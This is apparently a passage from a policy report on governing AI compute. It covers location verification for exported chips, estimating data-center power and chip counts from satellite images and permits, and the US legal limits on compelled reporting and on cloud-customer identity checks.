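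The association's objection also applies only to signal timing, which is one of several permitted methods. Inspections and attestations have already been used and tested, and the June text limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Concerns about feasibility are therefore a weak reason to reject the act, though they make it doubtful that signal timing will soon cover every exported chip.

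### Remote shutdown and backdoors

Location checks are technically separate from kill switches, though some critics fear that a chip that can report its location could also be shut down remotely. A timing check needs only a signed reply, so it can work on a chip that doesn't respond to shutdown commands. Geofencing combines the two functions by disabling a chip outside an approved area.

The June text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that could hinder a chip's functions. It also doesn't direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware or to undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements. The text preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so a future Secretary could try to require shutdown features under a different law.

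CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The comparison is poor because a timing check does not need to decrypt anything. The group also argues that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This claim is harder to accept because the June text would let Commerce keep its own record of every exported chip's location and user.

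The security risk from ordinary bugs deserves more attention. In the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton points out that the keys for signing replies are in the chip's trusted execution environment, which protects data even from the computer's operator. He argues that giving it a path to the network would create a new way to attack it and would defeat its purpose. Some export-controlled chips don't have a trusted execution environment.

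CSET considered three ways of signing the replies. Software is the cheapest but least secure. New hardware is the most secure, but it would not help with chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip, as a compromise. Dalton regards this as the least bad option.

His conclusion seems too strong, because the computer containing the chip could pass it the random number and return the signature without exposing customer data. But a mistake in firmware installed on millions of chips could still be very damaging, and the code would need outside review before Commerce required its use.

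Dalton also worries about attacks on the landmarks. CSET thinks a global network would need between 39 and 500 landmarks. An attacker who overloaded them or slowed their connections could make chips fail the check even when they are where they should be. This wouldn't make a smuggled chip look nearer, but a smuggler might go unnoticed among the false alarms. An attacker who took control of a landmark could do more harm by forging confirmations, though checking each chip from several landmarks would make that harder.

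Foreign buyers may care less about these technical distinctions than about whether the United States can interfere with their chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the 2025 bill and asks whether such controls would preserve trust in American technology. The buyers' concern is reasonable, because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate advanced chips, and a system would verify the license before a chip could connect to others. Under that bill, the United States could disable a cluster abroad by refusing to renew its license.

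## Finding and sizing clusters from outside

Location checks need cooperation from an owner or seller, or a chip built to support them. Researchers with none of these have still found and measured many of the world's largest clusters. As their methods improve, filing a false report becomes riskier for an owner, but governments also have less need for the reports.

### How Epoch AI measures a data center

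The most detailed public effort is a database of frontier data centers that Epoch AI launched in November 2025. Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* that the true capacity of these sites had until then "remained opaque", although companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on them.

A search usually begins with a tip. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings that matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. Researchers also find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

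From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Three things distinguish it: cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of the fans predict how much heat a unit can remove. It then calculates

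IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

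At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model puts their capacity at 210.5 MW, and the cooling-water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

The model is usually less precise than that. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same figures, so the model is probably somewhat less accurate at new sites. A separate analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

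Permits help catch such mistakes. Data centers in the United States normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the generators' number and power. Companies often buy enough generators to run the whole site, though this is less true of the largest sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. But they describe plans, which can change, and many governments don't put them online.

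Epoch AI drew on six sources, including the cooling units, the substations and the gas turbines, to estimate power at the Stargate site in Abilene. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Checking what companies say

Company statements are often the only source for the number and type of chips, but they aren't always reliable about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, with images of its site at Ajman. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August, though Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna originally promised that the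 site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

Images can also show that a company has broken a rule. In 2024 xAI sought to power its Colossus site in Memphis with gas turbines, and its permits covered 15 temporary ones. Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After the public complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an October image showed 12.

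In both cases, people already knew about the site. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or following what happens inside finished ones. They are best for tracking construction, when a site changes visibly from month to month.

### How much the database covers

Epoch AI's data center database started with just over a dozen sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 it had more than 60, with about 27 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The latest totals on Epoch AI's *data centers* page cover 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW.

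By December 3 coverage had reached the 46 percent cited earlier. The range around that figure is wide (30 to 79 percent) because both the sites' capacity and the world total are estimates. Coverage also falls quickly if nobody maintains the database. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if Epoch AI recorded nothing new for seven months, its share would drop from 46 to 23 percent.

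The average site in the database has an IT power of 157 MW, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The database also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

Other public sources are worse. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) describes abandoning an article because he couldn't find out how many data centers companies had built in the United States in 2025. Even specialists disagree about the largest sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

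### From megawatts to chips

Power is what outsiders measure best, but most reporting thresholds depend on computing capacity. To convert one to the other, Epoch AI uses

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and fans in the same server as the chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers.

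A site that can draw 100 MW in total has 83.3 MW of IT power if its peak PUE is 1.2. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, but *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the rating of an eight-chip server as 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 1.45 kW per chip, so the site could hold about 57,000 H100s, or 49,000 if its peak PUE is 1.4.

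The results are very different for other chips. The table uses Parshall's server ratings for the Nvidia chips and, for the others, Epoch AI's estimates of power and capacity at two sites.

| Chips at the 100 MW site | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at peak PUE 1.2 | At peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200, liquid-cooled | 0.75 kW | 111,000 | 95,000 |
| Nvidia B200, air-cooled | 0.91 kW | 92,000 | 79,000 |
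| Amazon's chips, as at New Carlisle | 1.27 kW | 66,000 | 56,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 57,000 | 49,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 2.10 kW | 40,000 | 34,000 |

The same 100 MW could thus power 34,000 to 111,000 H100-equivalents, or none if the building holds ordinary web servers. The type of chip affects the estimate much more than the cooling does.

The H100 row seems about right. The first Colossus cluster had 200,000 H100s and H200s and needed about 300 MW, which is 67,000 chips per 100 MW. That is a sixth more than the table's higher figure.

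Misreading a site's power figure could widen the range. A developer that advertises "100 MW" may mean IT power alone, which would raise the GB200 figure to 133,000. Utility records show consumption, which Epoch AI says typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a site that averages 100 MW could probably draw between 125 and 167 MW at its peak.

Whether this precision is good enough depends on the size of the site. The threshold in Biden's executive order was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s running at 16 bits. A site below roughly 75 MW would fall short of it with any of these chips, and a site above 300 MW would exceed it with any of them. Between those sizes, an outsider would need to know which chips were inside. An outsider also couldn't apply the order's network test, because the cables are indoors or underground. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data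 center whether or not a network connects them.

### A cluster in Inner Mongolia

Outsiders have few permits or company figures to work with for Huawei's campus at Horinger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) starts with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings and excludes the north zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings have an estimated 286 MW of IT power.

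The researchers then looked for signs of activity. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running, with a combined 170 MW according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry.

Images don't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That range is so wide that the cluster could be above or below the order's threshold. It is much more certain that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is far larger, by about 14 times on the central estimate.

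Inferring a cluster's chips from sales works well for Huawei, which makes its own, but would work badly for a Chinese company with smuggled hardware, because those chips don't appear in its known purchases. If the same 170 MW powered air-cooled B200s, the cluster would have about 188,000 H100-equivalents, more than double the estimate, and the building could look the same in satellite images.

### The Pilz dataset

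For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors started from announcements instead of buildings. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, producing about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and had two Chinese-language analysts search separately.

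The resulting dataset contains about 500 systems that began operating in 2019 or later and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 it covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

Coverage varied widely by owner. The dataset included 43 percent of the chips Meta was thought to own, about 5 percent of Google's Nvidia chips, and none of Apple's. It covered 20 to 37 percent of all H100s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Companies that rent out or sell hardware like to publicize big installations, whereas Google had little reason to describe chips it used only internally.

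The dataset is therefore unreliable for comparing companies, and Pilz and his co-authors don't use it that way. They put more trust in two broad findings. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, and the true shift may be larger because companies disclose less than governments and universities. The United States had about 75 percent of total performance in 2025 and China about 15 percent. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate uses entirely different evidence and gives similar shares, 72 and 10 percent, so the rough split by location is probably right.

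Earlier country figures are less reliable. China's share appears to have reached 40 percent in early 2022, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that this could be an artifact of low coverage.

Chinese owners have good reason to keep their supercomputers secret, because announcements of them often led to American sanctions. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 list in 2022. Pilz et al. did not publish their method for finding Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost the information or begun to carry malware. Publishing a finding can therefore make its source unusable, which is a problem for any public database meant to check on secretive owners.

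### Would anyone find an undeclared site?

Epoch AI and Pilz's team mostly looked for sites whose owners weren't trying very hard to hide them, but a treaty would also have to deal with owners who try hard to hide their sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A cluster of 10,000 needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with nothing distinctive outside.

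The figure of 10,000 rests on one test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish a lower limit. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if an owner is actively hiding a site.

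Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a known company, and they think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million. That is still ten times the order's threshold, but a single cluster of that size would need roughly as much power as Colossus 2, which would be far harder to hide than the chip purchases. The missing chips are much more likely to be spread over many sites. Reconciling makers' and owners' records would reduce the number further.

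Other methods cover some of the gaps in satellite photographs:

- Infrared images can reveal a building that stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this highly feasible within a year, but warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.
- Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could point to a site that its owner hasn't declared, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests.
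- Customs data can show where the equipment went, and employees may come forward, though a small site has fewer of them.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less at night, so such a cluster would stand out if it had its own meter. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. British Columbia's power company combined readings from about 9,000 devices to locate illegal cannabis growers, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

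Meter readings wouldn't directly reveal a cluster that shares a meter with a large factory, so inspectors would have to visit many candidate sites. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the number of visits would be similar to the roughly 30,000 that American workplace safety inspectors make each year. That is a lot of inspections to look for clusters that may not exist. The method also requires access to utilities' data, which the United States could arrange at home but not in China. Parshall sets aside the privacy questions.

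These methods can be useful even if none of them proves anything alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what governments tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. For AI clusters, an unexplained building with an unusually large number of chillers would be a good reason to ask for a visit.

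### What outsiders find and what they miss

| Fact | Large new site in the United States | Small or shared site | Site in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and location | Usually known before it opens | Often missed | Known for some of the largest |
| Power | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | Hard to separate from other uses | Estimated mostly from cooling units |
| Chip type and number | Inferred, sometimes disclosed | Rarely known | Inferred from sales, and unreliable if chips were smuggled |
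| Owner of the chips | Often known | Often unknown | Sometimes known |
| Customers | Known for a few famous sites | Almost never known | Almost never known |

An owner would therefore have little chance of hiding a 200 MW site in Texas from the government, but it could more easily understate the site's computing capacity. Suppose it reported 60,000 H100-equivalents where Epoch AI had estimated 80,000. That difference, a factor of 1.33, is within the normal error of the power estimate alone, and uncertainty about the chips would add to that error. Officials would have no grounds to call the report false, though they might ask for purchase records. If the owner reported 20,000, officials would have a strong case for an inspection.

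For the largest American sites, a report would mainly add information about the chips and the customers, and little about location or power. Outsiders already know some customers. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* entry lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. But companies have announced such deals voluntarily, and Epoch AI says that the arrangement at any given site is often secret. Satellite images can't show how a cloud provider divides a building among its customers.

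Compulsory reports would add the most information about small American sites. A 5 MW cluster in a rented hall could have several thousand advanced chips and never appear in a public database, yet its owner could complete a report in an afternoon.

The gap is widest in China, where American reporting rules can do the least to close it. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Two years later, Liang found only three Chinese sites in Epoch AI's database. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since many of the 250 are probably small and some may never open. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center hubs and think only two of the sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

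Counting buildings in China also misses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Only customer checks are likely to reveal those rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs such checks, or something similar, to know how China is using computing power. But for chips inside China, satellite images and sales estimates may still be better evidence.

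## Legal limits on compelled reporting and customer surveillance

Satellite images can't show who rents the chips in a data center, so a government that wants to know has to require someone to report it. The US government can fairly easily make a company report its own hardware. Making a cloud provider report on its customers is harder, because the customers may have constitutional rights in the records and a 1986 statute restricts what the provider can hand over.

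### The power to survey industry

BIS based its 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act, which gives the President several different powers. Title I lets him make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III lets him pay for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including industrial base assessments, according to the service's general guide, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

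Section 705, in Title VII, is the legal basis for the assessments. It lets the President obtain information, require reports and inspect records as he considers necessary to administer the act, and it expressly covers studies of industry's capacity to support national defense. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and check that no other agency already has adequate data. Willfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for the owner of a $3.4 billion cluster, but an executive would take the prison term seriously.

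Biden's executive order used only this information-gathering power. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, stresses the difference in a commentary on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic. The institute thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, which it calls "an enormous escalation". In its view, Biden's precedent makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the act doesn't apply to AI at all, but doesn't make every demand under the act lawful.

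### Was the act stretched?

Critics thought even the request for information went too far. At a House hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Raimondo that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for securing supplies in wartime. She replied by citing other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a critical account from a free-market advocacy group. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, pointed out that Biden had used a Cold War law for an order partly about algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs.

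Some broader criticism of the act has little to do with surveys. In *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", but he is mainly concerned with subsidies. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quotes Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee in the late 1990s and early 2000s and called the act potentially the most dangerous American law. Gramm was reacting to President Clinton's use of the act in the California energy crisis. That use arguably bankrupted natural gas suppliers, which a questionnaire about chips would not do.

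The wartime argument is weak as a reading of the statute. Section 705 doesn't require a war, and presidents of both parties have used other parts of the act for vaccines, minerals and energy. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* concluded that the act's application to AI "can be substantial".

A better objection is that BIS proposed more than a study. Studies normally end, whereas companies would have reported every quarter for as long as they kept crossing the thresholds. BIS also wanted the results of safety tests. It argued that the armed forces would depend on the models, which is plausible, but collecting test results for that reason is very different from measuring industrial capacity. Counting large clusters is much closer to the kind of study Congress described, so a rule limited to hardware would have had a stronger legal basis than the one BIS wrote.

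No court has ruled on this, because the proposal never took effect. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But section 705 explicitly leaves much to the President's discretion, so a challenger would still have a difficult case.

The Defense Production Act may have expired, since most of its powers were due to end on September 30, 2026. In April a House committee approved a five-year extension 41 to 0, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House bill would limit Title I to declared emergencies, which wouldn't affect surveys. On November 16 the Department of War announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers about 3D printing, and the news site Newsroom America categorized the announcement under the Defense Production Act. This suggests the survey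 power is still in use, though a news site's label is weak evidence. By its own wording, section 705 also stays available for two years after the act lapses.

If BIS has the legal authority, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches is unlikely to stop it from requiring owners to report on their own clusters. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from salt producers. It held that such a demand is valid if the agency has the authority to make it, the request is reasonably definite and the information is relevant to the agency's inquiry. A demand for a cluster's owner, location and capacity would easily meet this standard.

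### Compelled speech

A company might also argue that a compulsory report violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are most likely to allow such requirements when the information is factual. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising. In 2015, a federal appeals court struck down a rule that made manufacturers say their products had not been found to be "conflict free", because this amounted to a confession of moral responsibility. In 2024, another appeals court blocked California from making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and extremism.

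A cluster's address and peak speed are plain facts. A requirement that developers report how dangerous their models are would be easier to challenge, because it involves contested judgments. Representative McIver's siting bill might raise a narrower problem. It would make developers announce an estimated environmental impact in a press release and on signs, and they could dispute how the impact was estimated.

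Who receives the report also matters. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected the claim of an investment manager that had refused to tell the securities regulator what it held. The court treated a report to a regulator as much less troubling than a forced public statement. This supports BIS's position, because BIS would have kept owners' reports confidential.

A reporting requirement can be unconstitutional even if the government keeps the information confidential. California used to make charities give its attorney general the names of their major donors. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), partly because the state collected the names from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. A cloud provider's customer list might reveal political associations if it included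 advocacy groups or dissident publishers, although a chip inventory would not. A rule that collected every customer's name would therefore be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one limited to the largest customers.

### Bank records, hotel registers and phone locations

Courts have not decided whether the government can require reports on customers who rent AI chips, so they would have to reason from cases about other businesses.

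The most helpful precedent for the government is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations required banks to keep copies of checks and to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the Supreme Court upheld both duties. Banks had no Fourth Amendment right to refuse the reports, because they were parties to the transactions and the reports were reasonable. Keeping the copies wasn't a search, since the government still needed legal process to see them. The Court didn't decide whether the domestic reports violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors who sued had shown that they made transactions that large.

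Two justices in the majority, Powell and Blackmun, treated the reporting threshold as constitutionally important. They joined on the understanding that the reports covered only large sums, and they warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions.

The Court later developed the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips he had given the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials.

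Businesses have more protection when officials demand records on the spot. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners couldn't have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being punished for refusing it. An administrative subpoena that the hotel could challenge would have been enough. The Court didn't question the duty to keep the register, and the right it recognized belonged to the hotel, not the guests.

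*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) gave customers themselves some protection. The Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records from his wireless carrier, but it limited this holding to location data. In June 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding 6 to 3 that police also conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a suspect's location history from Google. It distinguished location history from bank and phone records because location history reveals much more about a person, and because using an ordinary phone feature isn't really a choice to share one's movements.

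The majority also compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), this comparison lays the groundwork for protecting many kinds of cloud data, though *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law. Lower courts may resist, however, and Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found in 2025 that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

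### Applying the cases to cloud records

A cloud provider's records range from ordinary invoices to a customer's most valuable secrets, so no single court case covers them all. The table gives a rough guess at how courts would treat each kind.

| Record | Closest precedent | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and means of payment | *Shultz* and *Miller* | No warrant needed |
| Chip-hours used | *Miller* and *Smith* | Probably the same, since the provider measures them for its own bills |
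| IP addresses and times of each login | *Smith*, but also *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* | Unsettled for individuals, because the log may show roughly where a person has been |
| Code, training data and model weights | The passage on documents in *Chatrie* | Probably a warrant |
| Any customer's file, on demand | *Patel* | The provider must be able to object first |

Large AI customers are nearly all companies, but the privacy reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* is about people. A court is very unlikely to find that the number of H100s a company rents is "an intimate window into a person's life", in *Carpenter*'s phrase. A company would have a stronger privacy claim over its code and model weights.

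Foreign customers have the weakest claims. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from an American search. A customer in Jakarta with no other connection to the United States would probably be unprotected too, although its American provider could still object on its own behalf, as the hotels did in *Patel*.

The main untested issue is whether the government can require regular reporting in bulk. New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data on their hosts. A federal judge blocked it in 2019, finding that the wholesale collection of the companies' records was probably an unreasonable search. A rule requiring cloud providers to report every foreign customer each month would closely resemble that law, while a report on a few very large rentals would be more like the cash reports in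 *Shultz*.

*Patel* also affects physical inspections, because the Court recognized only four industries regulated so extensively that inspectors can generally arrive without a warrant or prior review: liquor, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. If Congress wanted surprise inspections of U.S. data centers, it would have to provide for warrants or persuade a court to add data centers to that list. For chips abroad, BIS could ask the buyer to agree to inspections as a condition of the export license.

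### The Stored Communications Act

The training reports in the January 2024 proposal on foreign customers raised a more immediate legal problem. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with exceptions such as consent or an emergency.

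Salgado and Litt (2024) concluded in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the act appeared to bar cloud providers from giving Commerce the information its proposal required. The proposal didn't mention this conflict. Salgado used to oversee law enforcement requests at Google, and Litt was the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence. Neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute. Commerce relied on a general emergency powers law from the 1970s, which normally gives way to a later, more specific law like the Stored Communications Act.

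The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, agreed in its comment on the proposal. It thought the government would need at least a subpoena for most of the information and might need a court order for login addresses. It urged Commerce to drop the reports or limit them to providers that the 1986 act doesn't cover.

This conflict is easier to fix than a constitutional one, because Congress could add an exception. Commerce could also use subpoenas in individual investigations, but it would need to suspect a customer first, whereas automatic reports are meant to reveal customers nobody suspects. A provider might argue that a privately negotiated rental of thousands of chips isn't a service "to the public", but it would be taking a legal risk with its best customers.

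The 2026 remote access rule largely avoids the conflict because it works through license applications. A Chinese-owned customer that wants the computing power has a reason to let the data center name it in the application, and the 1986 act allows disclosure with the customer's consent. Consent would be harder to get if BIS later wanted regular reports on customers who needed no license.

### Objections to the 2024 customer checks

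The identity checks in the same proposal didn't conflict with the 1986 act, because providers would have kept most of the information themselves. The checks drew the broadest opposition, mainly because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking American customers too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for companies such as web hosts and cloud providers, wrote that Commerce shouldn't require "everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet".

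A driver's license doesn't prove that somebody is American, because foreign visitors can get one. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought the practical options were a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. Commerce's proposal didn't specify which documents were acceptable, and providers would probably have kept copies to show auditors that they had checked. The Center wanted Commerce to list the acceptable documents and require providers to destroy their copies promptly after verification.

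The proposal also covered much more than rented AI chips. It included proxy services and networks that speed up the delivery of websites, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues pointed out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a note from the law firm Fenwick. The Coalition worried that cautious providers would also apply it to blogging platforms and online photo storage. People living under repressive governments use some of these services to hide from the authorities, and they would have had to give their names and addresses to an American company or go without.

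The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, likewise warned of harm to civil society groups abroad in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). It expected governments to demand the stored data and hackers to try to steal it. None of these commenters had measured how many people would stop using the services. The concern is still reasonable, because a journalist who fears prison may avoid the services even if exposure is unlikely.

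The training reports could have deterred researchers too, because they covered models whose "potential capabilities" could help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought this definition might cover almost any generative model. Commerce intended to narrow it with technical criteria, but hadn't published them and apparently planned to do so without taking comments. A university group in Nairobi therefore couldn't have known whether training a modest language model on an American cloud would get it reported to the US government.

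Much of the burden in the 2024 proposal depended on nationality. Providers would have had to keep foreigners' details for two years after an account closed, while Americans' accounts would have been exempt after verification. The Center considered this disproportionate because it applied to every foreign customer, regardless of the account's size or use. A Canadian hobbyist would have faced the same identity check as a Chinese military supplier. The 2026 rule also depends on nationality, but it singles out specific countries.

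Commenters had good reason to expect the checks to expand. The identity rules began in 2021 as a measure against hackers, and in 2023 Biden added reports on AI training. The Coalition quotes the Motion Picture Association's argument that web hosting and domain registration should count as covered services. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on an earlier version, recommended considering broader checks on business customers because some of the harm from anonymous accounts falls on people other than the provider. This is a fair economic argument for some checks, but it also shows how quickly a program aimed at foreign hackers could expand to cover everybody.

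Other objections concerned Commerce's authority. The Coalition doubted that emergency powers over foreign transactions let Commerce regulate dealings entirely between Americans, and the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer lobbying group, also thought the agency had exceeded its powers. Commerce could reply that checking Americans was only a step toward identifying foreigners, but this is less convincing if most of the people checked are American.

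Some also doubted that the checks would work. The Coalition cites a 2023 report in which the President's telecommunications advisory committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) saw more potential in another part of the proposal, which would let Commerce exempt providers with good programs for deterring abuse. Both were discussing hackers, who can rent a $10 server with a stolen identity, so their doubts apply less to large AI rentals.

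### What banks have learned

Banks' decades of experience with KYC checks suggest that the cost depends heavily on who is being checked. Commerce estimated that an identity check would take a provider 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition countered with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Nearly all of the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees working on KYC.

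The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for these reviews and benefits from making them look expensive. Reviewing a multinational client is also much harder than checking one person's passport. Commerce's figure still seems low for reviewing a company with several layers of owners. The Coalition adds that a small provider could need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up its program.

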